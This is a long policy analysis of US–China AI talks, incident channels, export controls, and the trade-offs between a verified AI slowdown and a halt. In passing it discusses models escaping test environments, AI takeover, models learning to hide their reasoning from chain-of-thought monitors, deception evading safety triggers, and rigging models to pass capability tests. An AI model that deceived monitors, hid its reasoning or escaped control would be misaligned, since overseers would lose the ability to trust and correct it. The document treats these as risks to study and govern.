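| Name of the dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
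| Its status in September | The countries "established" it | The countries agreed to establish it |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Serious incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shared vocabulary | Both leaders will use "super intelligence" | No such agreement |
| Military use, in November | People must be involved in major decisions | No mention |

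The two sides also differ over vocabulary. The White House announced that both would call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) does not include the term. Two months later, Xinhua's report on Shenzhen used it only in a paraphrase of Trump.

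If the governments ever negotiated a limit, they would need a term other than "super intelligence" for the systems that MIRI and the AI Futures Project fear, because a ban on "super intelligence" in the White House's sense would cover spam filters. They would also have to explain the difference to the public.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Bessent expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue, but neither his remarks afterwards nor the Chinese report mentioned a session. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the next session was planned for that month.

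### Human control of military decisions

The one new result Bessent announced after Shenzhen concerned military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways in a single interview. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A rule about any military decision would apply to a drone choosing a target, while one limited to major operations might require only that a general approve the start of a campaign.

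The Chinese report, 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), is more general. Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, but did not single out the armed forces. He may have accepted the American wording in private, but China would find it easier to back away from a promise that only an American official had described.

Biden and Xi had already reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, when they affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Extending the principle to other weapons would be worthwhile if both militaries followed it, though neither could easily check the software in the other's drones.

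The military understanding would not delay superintelligence, because a government could build a superintelligent system and have an officer approve its orders. If Bessent described the understanding correctly, it could make a slowdown harder to enforce by ruling out Davidson's idea of AI systems that bomb a cheater's data centres without human approval.

### The incident channel

Both governments confirm that they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither has explained how it would work. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. Bessent later said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Public statements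 do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

The most detailed Chinese agenda comes from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. In its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, people involved in the talks on the Chinese side say the governments had very little time in September and left specific problems for November. Yuyuan Tantian suggests that the two sides first define what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then agree which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report.

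The question about failing to report is the hardest, and American statements have not addressed it. Reporting an incident can be embarrassing and reveal how capable a secret model is. A government might reasonably keep quiet about a model that escaped its test environment if the escape showed that the country's developers were a year ahead. Without a penalty for silence, governments would mostly use the channel to warn of incidents that the other side was likely to discover anyway.

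The usefulness of a channel between the two governments would also depend on how quickly companies inform their own governments. After the Hugging Face attack in July, an American official with a direct line to Beijing could not have named the source until OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. A useful channel would therefore need domestic rules requiring developers to monitor their models and report problems immediately.

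A phone line to Beijing also helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two armed forces agreed this September to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The balloon case suggests that the two sides should agree in advance who must answer a call and how soon.

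Despite these gaps, a working channel would help a later slowdown or moratorium. If inspectors found ambiguous evidence, a quick explanation could prevent a false alarm from leading to an attack. Officials could practise such exchanges after ordinary accidents, long before a treaty existed.

### What the American government wants

Trump's first priority is to stay ahead in AI. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). After agreeing to the incident channel that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

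The administration also refuses to let talks lead to international regulation. Kratsios wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

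These statements rule out something like the MIRI agreement, with its Technical Body and its inspectors inside American companies. They leave more room for a deal in which each government kept its own regulators. Plan A partly fits this description, since each government would police its own companies, but it would also bring Chinese auditors into American data centres and invite other countries to join.

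Fear of accidents also appears in American statements, though less strongly. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing models. This would do the United States little harm if its officials withheld the most sensitive tests. Knowing how an American laboratory checks whether a model can design a pathogen might help a Chinese laboratory run the same check, or help someone else rig a model to pass it.

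### What the Chinese government wants

Xi has been more willing than Trump to talk about losing control of AI. At the September summit he said that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", and he repeated the idea in Shenzhen. These statements didn't commit him to any action, and Kokotajlo suspects that Chinese leaders don't yet take the danger seriously. But the statements would make it slightly awkward for China to reject a proposal whose stated purpose was human control.

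The Chinese Communist Party wants control over the content AI produces as well as over what AI does. Rules from 2023 require chatbots that serve the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". A party this concerned with control has a strong motive to restrain a company whose AI might become more powerful than the state, which fits Tegmark's argument about self-interest. The same motive could equally lead Beijing to put a superintelligence project under party command instead of stopping it.

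Xi is also trying to catch up. At a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025, he called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, and for AI that was safe, reliable and controllable. Chinese officials see these goals as compatible. Because they want both, they would probably judge a slowdown partly by whether it left China time to build its own chip industry.

Some leading Chinese scientists want stricter limits than either government has proposed. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, joined Hinton, Bengio and others in a statement issued in Beijing that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Enforcing this rule would restrict the automated research that could cause an intelligence explosion. Yao and Zhang were not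 writing on behalf of the Chinese government.

China also wants a larger forum. Yuyuan Tantian's agenda includes full Chinese participation in discussions of AI and a voice for more countries. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Such a body would increase China's influence among countries that have no frontier AI companies, which is one reason the United States would resist it.

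### Export controls as a bargaining matter

Better chips are the most obvious thing China wants from the United States. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls again, including on data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said after the summit that Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier, was still the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that the leaders did not resolve.

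It is unclear how much China would value relief from export controls. Bessent reported that China had ordered few H200 chips and attributed this to its effort to build its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. China may not need the H200 much, or it may be protecting its own chipmakers or holding out for a better chip. The extensive smuggling of Nvidia chips suggests that Chinese developers, at least, still want them.

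The United States could offer China better chips in exchange for verification, licensing them only for registered data centres that accepted location checks and monitors. China would get legal compute, and inspectors would start with an accurate list of those chips. Companies that could buy chips openly would also have less reason to pay smugglers.

China might refuse the monitors. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, an older chip made for the Chinese market, and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. China would find it easier to accept a monitor that both countries had designed and tested than one built into an American product.

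The United States could not easily take chips back if China accepted a shipment, kept to the agreement for a year and then expelled the inspectors. Washington could deliver the chips in small batches, each dependent on successful inspections, so that China would always have more to gain by staying in the agreement. Washington would also have to persuade its own officials. Bessent had voiced differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he played them down after the summit.

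### Smaller bargains and their price

A full slowdown is a lot to ask of two governments that have yet to define an incident. Several smaller deals would ask less.

| Deal | What the United States gives up | What China gives up | What inspectors need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules for the incident channel | Some secrecy about accidents | The same | Nothing new |
| Joint risk guidelines and work on verification | Some knowledge of its tests and monitors | The same | Shared trials of equipment |
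| A limit on power for new data centres | Its fast growth in chips | Its ability to add electricity quickly | Satellite images and power records |
| Plan A | Much of its lead | Secrecy, and any hope of winning outright | Nearly everything |

IFP favours joint guidelines on risk and preparations for verification. The guidelines would overlap with the definitions that Yuyuan Tantian suggests. Agreeing on what counts as a serious loss of control would be a first step towards a limit that neither government could cross unknowingly. The definitions would not be binding, so a government could sign them and still race to develop AI.

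Preparing for verification could be more valuable, and there is a good precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States delayed ratifying it because of doubts about how well the size of explosions could be measured. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990 with new inspection rules. American and Chinese engineers could similarly test network taps and methods for re-running computing jobs on a rack that belonged to neither country and held no secret model. Each side could try to fool the equipment and tell the other what it found.

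A limit on the electrical power of new data centres would be the first of these deals to slow AI development. As with the 1963 test ban, each side could do much of the checking from outside the other's territory. The difficulty is choosing the limit. The next table shows what different rules would do over five years, starting from Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share of the compute added since 2022. The growth figures are illustrative.

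| Rule for new data centres | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 72 | 10 | 7.2 to 1 |
| Each adds power for 20 units a year | 172 | 110 | 1.6 to 1 |
| The same, but Chinese chips do half as much work per watt | 172 | 60 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Each grows by 20% a year | 179 | 25 | 7.2 to 1 |

China would presumably ask for an equal allowance, which would erase most of the American lead, and the United States for equal percentage growth, which would preserve it exactly. The third row shows why export controls would become part of the negotiations. Once electricity was the scarce input, efficient chips would be worth more, so China would press harder for access to Nvidia's best products.

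A power limit would also weaken as chips improved. If chips did 40% more work per watt each year, a gigawatt of capacity added five years from now would provide 5.4 times as much compute as one added today. The limit would not restrict software, so it resembles Davidson's proposal to freeze hardware and advance through software, and has much the same advantages and drawbacks.

### Wider efforts

Other governments and the United Nations have tried to move faster. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China did not sign. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

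Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. In Shenzhen, the American government had just rejected global rules, and it has a veto in the Security Council. The UN could still help a deal between the two powers, for example by supplying neutral experts to examine a disputed finding.

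### Why analysts expect narrow cooperation

Most analysts quoted by American and Asian news organisations expect modest steps at best. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in September, though they thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the new chip controls, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington threaten the improved relationship.

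Chinese commentators are somewhat more hopeful. Fudan University calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Yuyuan Tantian reports more optimism among the people it consulted in both countries than a few months earlier. One of them, the California state senator Jerry McNerney, suggested that his state could start cooperating before the federal government does. California can regulate the many AI companies based there, but it cannot change export controls or make a treaty. State-linked media have a reason to sound hopeful while their government is asking for concessions.

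The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, wants the governments' next discussions to cover what developers must do before releasing a system. This topic is realistic because both countries already test models and Bessent has offered to compare methods. But release rules would not apply to a model that a company used only for its own research, and an intelligence explosion could begin with such a model.

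The game theorist Robert Aumann made a further point in 1990 that supports the pessimists. In the stag hunt described earlier, a state that intends to race gets 3 if its rival halts and 2 if its rival races. It therefore wants its rival to halt, and has reason to promise that it will halt too. A friendly statement at a summit is weak evidence of what a government will do, because a government planning to cheat would make the same statement. Opening a data centre to foreign engineers would be stronger evidence, because a cheater would have more to lose by it.

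Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs are likely to take up much of that meeting. The two leaders have also agreed to write an action plan for the whole relationship, which would be an obvious place to define what counts as an AI incident and who answers when the other side calls.

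## Which would be more stable, a slowdown or a halt

Under both the MIRI agreement and Plan A, the United States and China would begin by counting the world's AI chips, inspecting each other's data centres and stopping large training runs. Companies would start training better models again after about a year under Plan A, but under the MIRI agreement they would wait until both governments agreed that it was safe, which might take decades.

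| Test | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties limit | The size of training runs, and research into better methods | What AI can do, under a ceiling that both governments raise together |
| How easily inspectors would see a breach | Any large training run is a breach, but small-scale research is hard to detect | They have to tell permitted training from banned training, with the help of public logs |
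| What a cheater gains | The only project in the world that is still advancing | Little from a small hidden project, but a great deal from turning legal data centres to banned methods |
| What collapse looks like | A race with old models, little new safety research and whatever chips the Council allowed | A race with better safety research and, by 2040, about 10,000 times as much compute |
| How long it has to last | Until both governments agree to resume | About ten years, or longer if alignment is still unsolved |
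| Who loses by signing | AI companies and their investors, and the United States, which gives up a race it is winning | The United States, which gives up much of its lead, and people whose jobs AI takes |

The two camps respect each other's plans. According to thezvi, Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. Plan A says a halt might turn out better than its own proposal. The camps disagree mainly about how long a deal could last and what AI could safely do in the meantime.

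### Plan S

Plan S is a short story about a halt, written by the same team as Plan A. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a Japanese consultancy's guide to the AI 2040 scenario, summarizes the plot. A new American president calls for a worldwide moratorium, and China agrees. The governments ban research into better algorithms and check that the chips they have tracked are not running large training jobs. People keep using existing models, and because companies no longer need chips for training, the computing power available to users roughly doubles. By the end of 2030, the agreement covers 99% of the world's AI compute and every advanced chip factory. Hidden projects appear in many places, but AI research becomes as disreputable among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress falls to a tenth of its former speed or less.

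The authors still prefer Plan A because they think even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" and restart the race. By then, researchers would have learned less about alignment than under Plan A. They concede that a halt is simpler, so well-meaning officials with little expertise would be less likely to get it wrong.

Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, has said that his preferred version of Plan S would have governments halt progress for at least three to five years and then resume it much more slowly than under Plan A. That is a milder halt than MIRI's, and Lifland and his co-authors prefer a slowdown. In his post for the AI Futures Project, Larsen asks for rival plans as detailed as Plan A, but nobody has yet written one for a long halt.

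### A hidden project when everyone else has stopped

Kokotajlo worries mainly that a halt would make a small covert project more valuable. Under Plan A, a government that hid 100,000 chips would be competing with legal companies that were still improving their AI. By 2034 in the story, the world has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s, so the hidden chips would be one in 600,000 of the total. Under a halt, the same project would progress slowly, but nobody else would be progressing at all.

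He imagines a halt so strict that governments have dismantled the chip industry. By 2040 the economy has recovered, but talks about how to restart AI development have dragged on for years. Since 2030 a covert project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient. The project is now a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence might follow a few years after that.

Much depends on those algorithms. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold cut in compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower. If an explosion would take a year with 100 million chips, it would take 6³ = 216 years with 100,000. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would cut that to 36 years, and a hundredfold gain to six. In the discussion of thezvi's survey, one commenter says that sudden design improvements that work with far less compute have been rare.

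A halt would also make such improvements harder to find, because the covert project would have to rely on its own staff and chips instead of copying published methods, as it could under Plan A. But if it succeeded, other countries would have only old models to defend themselves with.

A slowdown is more vulnerable than a halt to a government that openly and suddenly breaks the deal, because under Plan A that government would already have enormous data centres that it could turn to banned work. A halt is more vulnerable to a small and patient cheater, and Kokotajlo says it isn't obvious which weakness is worse. He says a halt that dismantled the chip industry might be as good as Plan A or better.

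### How much compute would be left to misuse

Supporters of a halt point out that it need not create a compute overhang. The MIRI draft only partly guarantees this, because it would not automatically stop chip production. Some readers of Plan A would go further, and one suggests that the United States, its allies and China destroy much of the existing chips, the factories and ASML's machines, and disperse the teams who know how to build them.

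If nobody made new AI chips and a tenth of the existing ones failed each year, about 35% would be left after ten years, or 11% if a fifth failed each year. A government that abandoned the halt would then need years to rebuild its chip supply, and its rival could respond in that time, whereas the rival might have only weeks if Plan A collapsed.

A scarcity of chips would help a hidden project too. If the world's stock fell from 50 million chips to 5 million, a government that had kept 100,000 in good condition would see its share rise from 0.2% to 2%. The proposal would also do more economic damage outside the AI industry than the reader who made it expects, because the factories and machines that make AI chips also make the processors in phones and laptops.

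### A fixed line and a moving ceiling

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that "no gas" was an easier rule for enemies to keep in the Second World War than "some gas" would have been, because nobody had to negotiate how much, where or against whom. Supporters of a halt similarly argue that everyone can understand a rule against training more capable AI, whereas under Plan A regulators would have to judge, month after month, which new systems were safe enough.

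One critic describes how this might go wrong. An Indian company publishes a paper on a data set that it says makes its model more pleasant to use, and India's regulator approves. Academics notice that the model also seems subtly smarter, although it scores no better on the standard tests, and they suspect that the paper leaves something out. They write to the American regulator, which is also receiving complaints that a European model is biased, that a Brazilian one is too persuasive and that a data centre in the ocean is harming fish. The academics' warning is the one that matters, but it is hard to pick out from the other complaints because it rests on an impression.

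Another supporter of a halt thinks Plan A makes sense only if governments become surprisingly competent, and says that less corruption in Washington after the 2028 election would make him favour it more. Lifland partly agrees. He thinks officials are more likely to cause a catastrophe by approving something too soon under Plan A than in the early years of a halt. But he argues that any government that wants to resume development will need regulators who can make these judgements, and that a long halt only postpones that need.

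MIRI's limit would also have to fall over time, because better training methods let developers build more capable systems with the same amount of computation. But the inspectors enforcing it could calculate the size of a training run, whereas Plan A's regulators would have to estimate the danger of a system nobody has built before.

### Outlasting governments

A ten-year slowdown starting in 2029 would have to survive two American presidential elections, and a thirty-year halt would have to survive seven. Raymond Arnold, whom thezvi cites on the plans, thinks the choice between a slowdown and a halt depends heavily on how long a deal would hold.

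Lifland puts the chance that a deal would dissolve or become badly weakened within five years at 35–40%, with wide uncertainty. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the group's own analysis gives about 48% within ten years. If both figures are right, a deal that survived its first five years would have only a 13–20% chance of failing in the next five. If that lower rate then held, a new deal would have about a one-in-four chance of lasting thirty years, compared with 6% if the early rate continued.

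Lifland guesses that a halt would weaken faster than a slowdown, because the more capable AI developed during a slowdown could help build better verification tools. He isn't confident, since rapid progress could also destabilize the deal. Larsen adds that such agreements often broke down in the war games his group ran. Supporters of a halt reply that governments should work on this problem after development has stopped, and that moving closer to dangerous capabilities wouldn't make a deal more stable.

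They also say that some technologies, such as human cloning and, to a lesser extent, nuclear power, have stayed under control for decades. Cloning is a weak comparison because few people stood to make money from it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI agreement, lists several reasons why AI is harder to stop than earlier technologies: private companies build it, making it more useful also makes it more dangerous, and the public does not yet fear it as it fears chemical or nuclear weapons. The market for CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, was worth about $10 billion when governments agreed to phase them out, while investors value Nvidia alone at trillions of dollars.

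Friedman doubts that inspections would make either kind of deal last. They can show whether a state is complying, but they can't give it a reason to keep complying as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. He thinks Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under shared rules. A halt would require less bargaining, because the parties would have no new wealth or research to divide. But they would also have fewer benefits to lose by leaving.

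### Whether AI can do the safety research

Lifland's main argument for a slowdown is that time is more useful when researchers have better AI. If a deal collapsed after three years, researchers under Plan A would have spent those years studying systems closer to the dangerous ones and using them to work on alignment. A halt would also have given the world three more years to prepare than a race would, but researchers would have made much less progress than under Plan A.

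Some supporters of a halt doubt that this work would be worth much. One says that the tasks current AI does well, or is likely to do well soon, are not the ones limiting alignment research. He also doubts that dozens of companies would use the best safety methods every time for years. As an example, he cites Anthropic and OpenAI training models against their own chain of thought. Such training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, so it can teach a model to hide what it is doing.

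If each of 30 companies had a 1% chance a year of making a serious mistake, the chance of at least one in five years would be about 78%. Most mistakes would not be catastrophic, and under Plan A rival companies would be checking the logs for them. But a plan with many developers needs safeguards that still work after one developer fails.

A halt would need some other way to solve alignment. MIRI's supporters often hope that more intelligent people could do it, produced by editing the genes of embryos or enhancing adult brains. Larsen says that in a better world he would be glad to wait for this. One researcher who is starting an organisation in this field thinks embryo engineering will probably work within a couple of decades, but that enhancing adults is much harder. The children would then need about 25 years to grow up and train, so a halt that relied on them might have to last more than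 40 years. Many countries also ban editing the genes of embryos, so governments would have to win a separate argument for allowing it.

### The authors' estimates

Lifland has estimated how well each plan would work if the United States attempted it from early 2029. The table gives his estimates, as Hamamoto reports them, and the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan happening. "Takeover" means that misaligned AI seizes control from people.

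| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI to gain time for safety work | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
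| D | Lets its companies race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Joins a halt | No estimate | No estimate | Included under "other" |

These are personal guesses, and Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. He gives no numbers for Plan S, so the table doesn't show whether a slowdown is better than a halt.

The authors disagree more about the chance of avoiding a takeover in a race than under Plan A. Kokotajlo puts the chance in a race at 10% and Greenblatt puts it at 55%, while all the authors' figures for Plan A are between 70% and 81%. Kokotajlo therefore expects a slowdown to improve the odds by at least 60 percentage points and Greenblatt by no more than 26, gains that would justify very different sacrifices.

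At the end of July, Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours somewhat more hopeful figures, putting the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20% and the chance of catastrophe even if it does at about 15% (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The second figure is below the 19–30% risk of takeover that the authors' other estimates imply. He may have become more optimistic, or been answering a slightly different question.

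Lifland's figures also imply that a failed slowdown would still do some good. If 48% of attempts decline and a slowdown that lasts carries a 10% risk of takeover, a slowdown that declines would have to carry a risk of about 48% for the total to be 28%. That is well below the 75% he gives for a race. Someone who shares Davidson's fear of the compute overhang might put that risk above 75%, and would then estimate a much higher total risk for Plan A.

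### Which beliefs favour each

Suppose a slowdown needs ten years and has a 52% chance of lasting that long, while a halt needs thirty years and has a 25% chance. If either collapses, there is a 60% risk of catastrophe. A halt that lasts leaves a 5% risk. The total risk from the halt is (0.75 × 60) + (0.25 × 5), or about 46%. The slowdown has a risk of about 29% from collapse alone, so it is safer overall if the risk in a slowdown that lasts is below about 34%. The next table changes these illustrative assumptions one at a time.

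| Assumption | The slowdown is safer if its risk when it lasts is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 34% |
| Deals are durable: 90% of slowdowns and 80% of halts last | 11% |
| A collapsed halt carries a risk of only 40%, because few chips are left | 5% |
| A collapsed slowdown carries a risk of only 40%, because AI has helped with alignment | 52% |

Someone who agrees with Soares that people and AI would probably settle on wrong answers about alignment would put the slowdown's risk above all of these thresholds. They should want a halt even if it would probably collapse. Someone who thinks near-expert AI can be contained and put to useful work might put the risk at 10% and should usually prefer a slowdown, though a halt becomes attractive if governments can keep agreements for decades or would actually shrink the stock of chips. Lifland similarly says that if deals rarely weakened over time,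 he would think the two plans close in value and the halt possibly better.

He would still want a halt to end within about 30 to 100 years, because a covert project might eventually succeed and because advanced AI could reduce other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Readers who give more weight to those dangers, or to the cures and wealth that a halt would delay, have a further reason to prefer a slowdown, while those who distrust regulators have a reason to prefer a halt, at least at first.

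### A slowdown that can stop, and a halt that can end

Soares thinks trying to carry out Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a halt and, according to thezvi, could imagine this working if people were especially competent and lucky. Less would depend on luck if the two governments agreed in advance which findings would stop development everywhere, such as a model that had deceived its monitors, the theft of a model's weights, or a large number of missing chips. Both would have to consent before development resumed. Governments would also be more willing to stop training than to destroy data centres, because stopping costs much less.

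A trigger based on deception could fail in the most dangerous case, since a system skilled enough at deception would not set it off. A halt triggered in 2033 would also begin with about 100 times as much compute as one begun in 2030, so the slowdown's overhang would remain. The parties could avoid this by limiting chips from the start. One member of Lightcone, an organisation that helped produce Plan A, guesses that tight limits on the supply of compute could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years, even if algorithms kept slowly improving.

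A halt could also turn into a slowdown. Lifland's version of Plan S would make that change after a few years, and MIRI's own route ends with building superintelligence under joint safety arrangements. Larsen says that once an international body began approving new systems, the world would be more or less back in Plan A. A supporter of a halt who debated this with him agrees that the plans are close, and thinks a government that had carried out all of Plan A would need only two or three more steps to reach a halt. This supporter most wants a pause of several years, long enough for people to start treating each new training run as dangerous.

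Starting with a halt has a practical advantage, because inspectors could enforce it with fairly crude tools while engineers finished the monitors that a slowdown needs. Restarting development would be the hard part. Either government could prolong a halt like MIRI's indefinitely. If the halt instead expired after five years unless both governments renewed it, the one that expected to win a race could end it by refusing to renew. The parties could lower the stakes by restarting in small steps, for example with a single larger training run in a jointly guarded data centre.

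Friedman would begin with much less than either plan. He recommends narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that each side can reverse, and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader, with something like Plan A as a distant possibility. Plan A's options for domestic regulation, published in August, move partly in this direction. Hamamoto reports that they include a rule that would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, three times the longest initial wait Amodei has proposed. A gradual approach requires less of both governments at each step, but if Kokotajlo's median forecast is right, they have about two years before AI takes over AI research.
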